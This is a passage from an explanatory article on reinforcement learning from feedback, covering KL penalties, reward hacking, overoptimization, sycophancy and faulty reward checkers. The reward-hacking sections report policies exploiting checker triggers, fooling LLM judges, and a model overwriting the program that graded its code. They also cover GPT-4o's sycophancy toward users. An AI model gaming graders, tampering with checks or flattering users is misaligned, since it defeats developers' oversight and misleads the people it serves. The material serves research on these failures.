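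The second test used molecules, which chemists can write as strings of characters. Training raised the share of valid strings from 30% to 36% and made the molecules easier to synthesize. But a score for how much a molecule resembles a drug fell from 0.68 to 0.42, although the reward included that score. Simple molecules with many carbon atoms scored well on the other parts of the reward and were already probable under the original network. During development, the policy also learned to earn reward by writing only "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, and Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for both. Staying close to a base model does not correct a faulty reward, as the section on reward hacking shows.

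One of the three algorithms added the frozen copy's log-probability to the reward but left out the rest of the KL divergence. The difference is important, because the penalty has two parts:

−KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[log ρ(y)] + entropy of π

The log-probability term rewards text that the base model finds likely. With that term alone, the policy should write a single best text every time. The entropy term rewards variety but doesn't distinguish varied English from varied gibberish, and Ziegler's group got gibberish when they tried an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. Together, the two terms give the tilted distribution.

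### A chatbot trained on people's reactions

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used the penalty to train chatbots on signals that people give without being asked. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs, each consisting of a person's message and a bot's reply. They scored these conversations for features such as positive sentiment, the number of words the person typed, and laughter, which they measured by counting "ha". The reward also included a bonus for asking questions.

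The bots learned only from these stored conversations, so that the researchers could check each policy before people talked to it. This makes Q-learning, the algorithm that Walker used for ELVIS, much harder. The algorithm estimates the future reward for each of the 20,000 words in the vocabulary and takes the highest estimate. When the estimates are noisy, the highest one is usually too high, often for a word that the data barely cover. If the bot talked to people while it learned, it would say the word and the resulting reward would correct the estimate. Training on stored data never corrects it, so the policy drifts towards words it has no information about. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model keeps the policy near replies that the data do cover.

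Ninety crowd workers then chatted with the bots and rated them on five scales from 1 to 7. The Q-learning bot trained without the KL penalty asked a question at every turn, always used the maximum of 30 tokens, and wrote sentences like "where did you say to me?" Its five ratings added up to 11.9 on average, and its fluency rating was 2.4. The same kind of bot trained with the penalty had a total of 14.0 and a fluency rating of 3.2. Bots with the penalty became polite and cheerful.

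In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that the trained models drew more positive reactions from people than the pretrained model they started from, but did not receive higher quality ratings. The experiment shows that the penalty prevented damage, but not that the implicit signals were a good reward.

Jaques and colleagues also trained bots on one signal at a time. Rewarding positive sentiment gave the highest total, 15.4, while using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as the reward gave 13.0. They concluded that implicit signals scale better than explicit ones. But people had rarely voted, so the difference reflects the shortage of votes more than their value.

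### Holding the divergence at a target

With a fixed β, nobody knows in advance how far the policy will move. Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the divergence and let a controller find β. After each batch, the controller computes the relative error

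e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 8 nats and the policy has reached 12, the relative error is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the policy has reached only 7.2 nats, β falls by 1%. The small steps prevent one noisy batch from upsetting the training.

The KL targets were 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones. For summaries, they went back to a fixed KL coefficient of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

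Because the sentiment classifier was a known reward, Ziegler's group could check how close training came to the optimum. They sampled many continuations from the base model and weighted each by e^(r/β) to estimate the average reward under the tilted distribution. After training on the usual two million continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the optimum at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The check worked only for small divergences, since the base model almost never writes the texts that dominate a strongly tilted distribution. Even in this simple setting, a trained policy may remain far from the distribution that the formula gives as its target.

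### Choosing the distribution first

With a KL penalty, developers choose a reward and a β, which determine the target distribution. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) instead start with the statistics that the output should have, for example that every text is about sport and half of the texts mention a woman. Among all distributions with those statistics, they select the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

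If every text must satisfy a yes-or-no condition, the target distribution is the base model with all failing texts removed, as in the last column of the five-output table. If only a set share of texts must satisfy the condition, the target is ρ(y) × e^(λφ(y)), rescaled, where φ(y) is 1 for texts that satisfy it and 0 for the others. To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues sample texts from the base model, weight each by e^(λφ(y)), and adjust λ until the weighted share of texts that satisfy the condition matches the goal.

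With a single feature, this is again a tilted distribution, with λ in place of 1/β. In one experiment, only 7.4% of the biographies a model wrote were about women. Raising the share to 50% requires λ = log(0.926/0.074), about 2.5, so a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, combined with a KL penalty with β = 0.40, would have the same optimum. Korbak and colleagues write that a reward for single texts cannot express such a goal, which is true of a reward alone but less so when a KL penalty with the right β is added. The practical advantage of the distributional method is that it calculates λ, whereas developers usually find β by trial and error.

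The methods also differ in how they train the policy. Khalifa and colleagues minimize KL(p ‖ π), where p is the target and π is the policy, while using the KL penalty amounts to minimizing KL(π ‖ p). The first divergence is large if the policy misses texts that belong to the target, whereas the second is large if the policy writes texts that don't belong, and it penalizes leaving out some good texts much less.

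In the update, the multiplier for a sampled text is its unscaled target probability divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If a text satisfies a yes-or-no condition and the policy already writes it 100 times as often as the base model, the multiplier is 0.01. REINFORCE would still use a multiplier of 1 and keep making the text more common.

Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments with yes-or-no conditions on GPT-2, such as including the word "Paris" or satisfying a sentiment classifier. They compared their method with three others:

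- REINFORCE soon met the conditions but moved very far from GPT-2, with output like "performance performance performance".
- REINFORCE with the unscaled target probability as its reward looked for the single most probable acceptable text. In one experiment, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism.
- KL-penalized training in the style of Ziegler's group met the conditions slightly more often than the distributional method, but its output was less varied and its training less stable. In the same experiment, two texts made up 80% of its samples.

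The tilted distribution cannot explain why those two texts make up 80% of the output. It preserves GPT-2's relative odds among acceptable texts, so the two could be that common only if they already dominated GPT-2's own positive texts. The policy must have failed to reach the target distribution during training.

The distributional method produced the least repetitive text and stayed closest to GPT-2, but it often fell short of its target statistics. The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%, below the target of 50%. In another experiment, the share of biographies about science rose from 1.5% to 20%, against a target of 40%.

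Korbak and colleagues later compared the approaches on six similar tasks with the smallest GPT-2. They again found that a KL penalty limited the policy's drift but still reduced variety, and that training was very unstable. They also improved the distributional method by subtracting a baseline from the multiplier, as REINFORCE does. With small batches, the improved version needed a million samples before half of its texts contained the word "amazing", and the original version never reached half.

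Both comparisons used small models and conditions that a program or classifier could check, and neither included human judgments of the texts. They also measured success partly by the divergence that the distributional method minimizes directly. They provide good evidence that KL-penalized training can lose variety that its own optimum would keep, but little evidence about RLHF with a reward model whose scores vary smoothly from text to text.

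### Why a small penalty can still end in collapse

Yes-or-no rewards became central again in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to train models on mathematics and programming. A program checks whether each answer is correct. Dymetman's analysis explains why such training can narrow a model's output to a few answers even with a KL penalty.

Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct scores 1, whether it repeats one correct solution or produces all of them. In theory, even a tiny penalty breaks this tie in favour of the policy closest to the base model, which keeps the full variety of correct solutions.

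The trouble starts when the policy can't reach that optimum. Its network may be unable to represent the distribution, and then training has to choose among imperfect policies. Dymetman compares two of them for the five-output model:

| | Outputs 1, 2 and 3 | Correct | KL from base | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied policy | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.908 |
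| Concentrated policy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.919 |

The varied policy nearly matches the ideal one but makes a few more errors. At β = 0.1 it scores higher on the objective than the concentrated policy. At β = 0.05 the concentrated policy scores higher, because the penalty is too small to outweigh its five-point advantage in correctness. If β is small enough, any gain in correctness raises the objective, however much variety is lost.

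Concentrated policies are also easier for a language model to learn. To repeat one solution, the model only has to give that solution's next token a high probability at each step, whereas producing all correct solutions in their original proportions requires getting the probabilities right wherever solutions branch.

Dymetman demonstrated the effect with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences correct. The policy's only input is the previous token, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token three times. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence. The six correct sequences with a different middle token, which the policy rarely produced, have about half of the probability in the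 ideal distribution.

This policy was limited by design, unlike a modern language model, which can see all of its earlier tokens. But a second version that could represent the ideal distribution also collapsed at small β, because the strong early push towards correctness concentrated the policy before it could reach that distribution. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β made the collapse much milder, which suggests that the order of training matters as well as the final β. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, and the example is too small to show how much of the lost variety in real models the argument explains.

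Dymetman recommends putting the target first in the divergence, as Khalifa and colleagues did. The order determines whether a model loses variety or correctness when it can't keep both. In the same toy experiment, the best policy with the target first kept its variety, but only 39% of its sequences were correct, barely more than the base model's 35%.

### Dropping the penalty in reasoning training

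Other researchers have instead removed the penalty. Dymetman reports that researchers on two 2025 projects, one of them the open-source training system DAPO, called it unnecessarily conservative for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

The formula for the optimum shows how the KL penalty can hold a model back. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy solves 88% of attempts at a problem that the base model solves half the time, but less than 1% of attempts at one that the base model solves once in a thousand. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the success rate on the harder problem to 96%, so the penalty is an obstacle only when it is too strong for the difficulty of the problem.

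Verifiable rewards also remove one reason for the KL penalty. A reward model is reliable only near the texts it was fitted to, whereas a program that checks the answer to an equation works equally well on any text. The other reason, preserving what the base model already knows, still applies.

Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested both sides of this trade-off in *APO*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter image-and-text model on 20,000 problems using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The scores below are from two benchmarks of mathematical problems with images.

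| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with a weaker penalty on hard problems | 66.1 | 40.1 |

Removing the penalty clearly helped on these problems, especially early in training. Later, the MathVista score of the model without the penalty began to fall, while the score of the model with it continued to rise slowly. On general benchmarks not focused on mathematics, the model with the penalty did consistently better, and its scores fluctuated less.

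The last row of the table comes from Hong and colleagues' proposal, which weakens the penalty only on correct answers, and more on harder questions. The model answers each question eight times. If half are wrong, β for the correct answers falls to 74% of its normal value. If seven are wrong, β for the correct one falls to 29%. This gave better results than either keeping the penalty unchanged or dropping it. The evidence comes from one small model, but the result fits the calculation above, in which a fixed β barely restricts easy problems and blocks hard ones.

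A toy experiment gives a different reason for keeping a penalty. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences made up of two symbols, rewarding it only if the entire sequence was right. For sequences seven symbols long, GRPO ended with an error rate of 14.5% with a KL penalty and 66.6% without one. For sequences eight symbols long, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. GRPO also limits the size of each update, as PPO does, but that limit alone did not keep the error rate low in this experiment.

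This task shows that a penalty can keep learning stable when rewards are rare. It can't show whether a penalty prevents forgetting, because it involves no general knowledge that training could destroy. It also doesn't contradict the results in favour of dropping the penalty, since a pretrained model that already solves many of its training problems gets rewards much more often.

Kaddour's own method samples several answers, tilts their current probabilities towards those with higher rewards, and trains the policy to match the result. Its error rate on the seven-symbol task was 6.9%. Each tilt starts from the policy just before the update, not the original base model, so it limits the size of each step but not how far the policy can eventually move from the base model. If the rewards stay fixed and the policy matches its target every time, ten steps with a strength of β = 1 lead to the same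 distribution as one step with β = 0.1.

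## Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for. An obvious case is the gibberish that Ziegler's group got from GPT-2 without a KL penalty. Most cases are harder to judge, so a definition has to specify which rewards can be hacked and how bad the result must be to count.

### A definition relative to the starting policy

The true reward is what developers want, and they usually can't compute it. The proxy is the reward they train on. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no proxy meets this standard. Even one that ranks every output correctly can fail:

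| Output | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Good summary | 1 | 1 |
| Clumsy summary | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always writes the clumsy summary scores 0.5 on the proxy reward and 0.6 on the true reward. A policy that writes the good summary 55% of the time and gibberish 45% of the time scores 0.55 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may mix outputs at random like this, only trivial cases are unhackable, such as a constant reward.

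If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling one hackable tells developers little about a particular training run. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare the trained policy with the one that training started from. Their definition has two conditions:

1. On the starting policy's behaviour, the proxy correlates positively with the true reward.
2. After training on the proxy, the policy has a lower true reward than it had at the start.

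The first condition excludes rewards that never measured the goal, such as Ziegler's reward with its sign reversed. Under the second, a policy that improves less than its reward suggests has not hacked the reward, as long as it is still better than it was at the start.

Researchers use a related term, overoptimization, for the stage at which further gains in the proxy lower the true reward. It can begin while the policy is still better than the initial policy.

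### Noise, wrong goals and side effects

Noise makes a reward exaggerate progress without necessarily reversing it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, a text with a proxy score of x has an expected true reward of

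x × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, a text that scores 2 on the proxy has an expected true reward of 1. Half of the apparent improvement is noise, but selecting for a higher proxy score still selects for better texts. Noise of this kind cannot make a policy worse than it was at the start. The eBay shoppers' ratings, however, had practically no correlation with the annotators' ratings, so they don't meet the first condition.

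A policy can also succeed at a badly chosen task without gaming the reward. Ziegler's copying summarizers did well if the true reward is what the labelers chose, but badly if it is what the researchers wanted. Anyone who calls a behavior reward hacking therefore has to specify which true reward they assume. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe the limits of their study, which measures errors in predicting the labels but not errors in the labels themselves.

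Finally, a reward can change behaviour in settings where developers never applied it. The policy receives no reward for this change, so it is a side effect of training. In OpenAI's "goblin" case, described below, a flawed reward produced a behaviour that then spread to other settings.

### BLEU and ROUGE as targets

Wu and colleagues ran into a mild version of the problem in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They first trained translation models by prediction, then refined them with reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts the sequences of up to four tokens that the translation shares with the reference, divides this count separately by the number of such sequences in the translation and in the reference, and takes the smaller result.

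On English–French translation, refinement with reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. People who knew both languages rated 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6. Their average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44, compared with 4.82 for human translations. Wu and colleagues offered several possible explanations for why the ratings didn't improve, including the small sample, the small gain in BLEU and a mismatch between BLEU and translation quality. They didn't use reinforcement learning in their experiments on Google's production data.

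This case does not meet the second condition, because a drop of 0.02 on 500 sentences is too small to count as harm. The proxy rose and the true reward barely changed.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) got a much worse result with ROUGE. They trained a summarizer on news articles by prediction, then continued training with either ROUGE alone or a mixture of ROUGE and prediction. Their reward was ROUGE-L, which credits words that occur in the same order as in the reference, even with gaps between them. Five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10.

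| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE and prediction | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst summaries. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, began well but ended in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." It still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the summary from prediction training. A stray "in" or "and" can match a word in the reference, and ROUGE does not measure whether the sentence around it makes sense.

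If human ratings stand for the true reward, this meets both conditions for reward hacking, because ROUGE carries some information about ordinary summaries and both human ratings fell below their starting level. Other researchers noticed the problem. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used a mixed loss in every reinforcement learning experiment to keep the text readable. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left another group's purely reward-trained model out of its comparison because the model's output was hard to read.

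### Learning to summarize from human feedback

A reward model trained on people's choices should be a better proxy for summary quality than ROUGE. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested how much better it was, and how far they could optimize against it before the summaries got worse, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters were first trained to predict these summaries. Labelers then compared pairs of summaries, and the final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. The rest of the training followed Ziegler's method, with both the reward model and the policy starting from a model trained to predict the summaries.

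Stiennon's group put much of its effort into the labels. It trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout the project. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on prediction. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did even better. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, but after Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries a perfect score of 7, compared with 23% of the authors' summaries. The policies also summarized news articles well without any training on news.

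Stiennon and colleagues tested the limits of their reward model by training a series of policies on an earlier version of it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written reference summaries. They liked the summaries more after light optimization, as the reward model predicted. As optimization grew stronger, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices.

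The most extreme policy was about 250 nats from its starting point, whereas the project's final policies were between 14 and 18. Stiennon and colleagues describe its summaries as long, poor and full of quirks, though they still gave the gist of the post. The reward model had not changed, but the policy was now writing summaries unlike those people had compared, and the model's scores for these no longer correlated with human preferences.

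Tests on edited summaries showed that the larger reward model was biased towards length, a weakness that a policy could exploit. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. The reward models were good at detecting when a summary swapped two people's roles, and the larger one scored the original higher 97% of the time.

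The smaller reward model also favored summaries that asked for advice. Many Reddit posts in the training data end with such a request. When Stiennon's group added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice, the smaller model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time. The larger model did this much less often.

ROUGE was still a worse target. When Stiennon and colleagues selected the best of N summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by reward model. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from prediction-trained models. For summaries from the policies trained on human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward model's was 62%.

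### Overoptimization curves

Measuring the full rise and fall of the true reward takes more human judgments than most projects can collect. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", which supplied the preference labels and defined the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

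They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to 0. The gold score followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model stops being a useful guide. Both coefficients depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so developers can calculate it without training anything.

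The table uses made-up coefficients to show the shape of the curves. Both methods use α = 1, with β = 0.25 for best-of-n and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| Method | KL, in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Best of 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 (peak) |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
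| Reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.0 | 8.00 | −0.32 |

For the best of 60,000, for example, the score is 3.16 × (1 − 0.25 × 3.16) = 0.66. For reinforcement learning at 25 nats, it is 5 × (1 − 0.5 × log 5) = 0.98. Both policies are past their peak but still better than the starting policy. Only the last policy in the table has hacked its reward in Laidlaw's sense.

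Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 7.4 to about 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from the same reward model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

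Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimization. Best-of-n only chooses among texts the starting policy writes, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one. The same divergence in nats therefore corresponds to different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

Scores on individual questions are much less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model is also imperfect, so the curves show how the proxy diverges from the gold model and may not match human opinion.

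The same pattern appears in direct alignment algorithms, newer methods that train the policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true reward. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

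### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao's group had no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. Leaving out constants that don't affect its shape,

gain ∝ √( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developers allow.

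They derived it from a simplified model in which each text's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts and give no information about any others. The best of m draws is roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so the data limit the gain to about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. A policy with a budget of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies.

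Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, but raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter. The useful divergence rises from roughly 8 to 13 nats, and diverging further risks overoptimization.

Real texts are not independent, since a reward model can learn something about one summary from another. Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao's with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

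### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

The same kind of failure later affected a public product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

That May, OpenAI published an account attributing the problem to several changes that had each looked useful on their own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' votes can favour agreeable answers, even though a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

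Automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch.

The case fits both conditions. The votes carried real information about quality, and OpenAI judged the result worse than the version it replaced. But the update included several changes, and the account doesn't measure how much the votes alone contributed.

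### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", mostly in metaphors, rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. These users received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other users.

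OpenAI then compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Its developers had wanted playful language and had unknowingly rewarded one kind of it more highly.

The reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but during training creature words also became more common in responses without it, by nearly the same proportion. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, which can reinforce a habit even after the reward is removed. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

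In the Nerdy setting, this is at most a mild case of reward hacking. The metaphors earned reward for a superficial feature of playfulness, but OpenAI reports no evidence that the responses became worse. Outside that setting, the goblins earned no reward, so they were a side effect.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool telling the model not to mention the creatures.

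### Errors in program-checked rewards

RLVR, in which a program checks each answer, was supposed to avoid most of these problems, but the programs also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors.

Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were exactly equivalent to the reference. Software tests tend to err by accepting wrong code. An automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. Language models used as judges can be even easier to fool. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase made one 70-billion-parameter model accept wrong answers about 81% of the time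 on average.

For random errors, the important quantity is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.1 and a correct one 0.8. The difference, called J, is 0.7, so the policy still learns to give correct answers, but from a weaker signal. If J is 0, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards had no errors. Other models tolerated much less error, and some improved even on random rewards (see the section on loss of variety).

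Checker errors are far more dangerous when the policy can trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. A checker's initial error rate matters less than whether the policy can find the trigger and repeat it. When one group trained a policy against a judge that wrongly rewarded stock openings, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

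A reward that accepts some wrong answers does not always lead to hacking. Incomplete tests in one set of programming problems added 8.4 points to the training reward, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed, and the errors did not increase during training. Like Google's BLEU gain, this reward overstated the improvement without making the policy worse.

Some policies can alter the checker itself. In one experiment, the model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its early tries at this failed and it went back to solving problems, but it later succeeded, and by the end 99.9% of its attempts were hacks.

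A policy can hack its reward without any representation of that reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests out of habit is hacking without seeking reward, while a reward-seeker may behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

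To measure reward-seeking, researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One set described a grader that prefers a certain coding style and an authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The more a model follows the grader, the more the two copies differ in style. This difference grew over a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In another model, training that produced reward hacking raised the difference from 33 to 86 percentage points, so reward hacking and reward-seeking can develop together.

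### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, before the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more than early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far, but it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence. For a policy π and a starting policy ρ, it is

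χ² = E[π(y) / ρ(y)] − 1, averaged over texts from π

A text that has become 100 times as probable contributes 100 to the average in the chi-squared penalty but only 4.6 to the average in the KL divergence, so the chi-squared penalty is much larger for texts that the starting policy almost never produced.

It also gives a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and gains are measured in standard deviations,

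true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² )

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1. With χ² = 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen. A more accurate proxy shrinks the subtracted term and allows the policy to move further. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² penalties, applied to the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, prevented hacking better than the usual KL penalty. However, developers rarely know r.

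Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because people judge the texts that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the gold score by β × d × log k if α and β stay the same and the distances add up. In the earlier example at 25 nats, two rounds would raise the score from 0.98 to 2.71. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the formula's gains grow without limit as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

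Developers can also train several reward models and use the average or the lowest of their scores. If three models give a strange text scores of 4, 3.5 and −1, using the lowest removes the incentive to write it. Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles among the methods that reduce overoptimization. Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their models share, and models trained on similar data often share mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading language models used as judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

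When programs check outputs to assign rewards, developers can repair the checkers. One group trained a judge to reject the tokens that had fooled it, which cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42. A new search still found tokens that fooled retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. For one set of software agents, closing loopholes in the graders reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success rate.

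Another group alternated between the faulty checker and a fully reliable one. Using the reliable checker every tenth step was enough when the error had only held the policy back. When the error had caused a collapse, training needed the reliable checker every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger.

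## Fluency collapse and language drift

Training on a reward can damage a model's language. In fluency collapse, the model stops writing grammatical, coherent text, as when Ziegler's group trained without a KL penalty and got gibberish. In language drift, which is more gradual, an agent's words depart from their ordinary form or meaning, often while it gets better at its task. Researchers first studied drift in agents that learned by exchanging messages with each other.

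### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds:

- Structural drift affects grammar and fluency. One of their agents described a picture with a sentence that began "it is camping camping".
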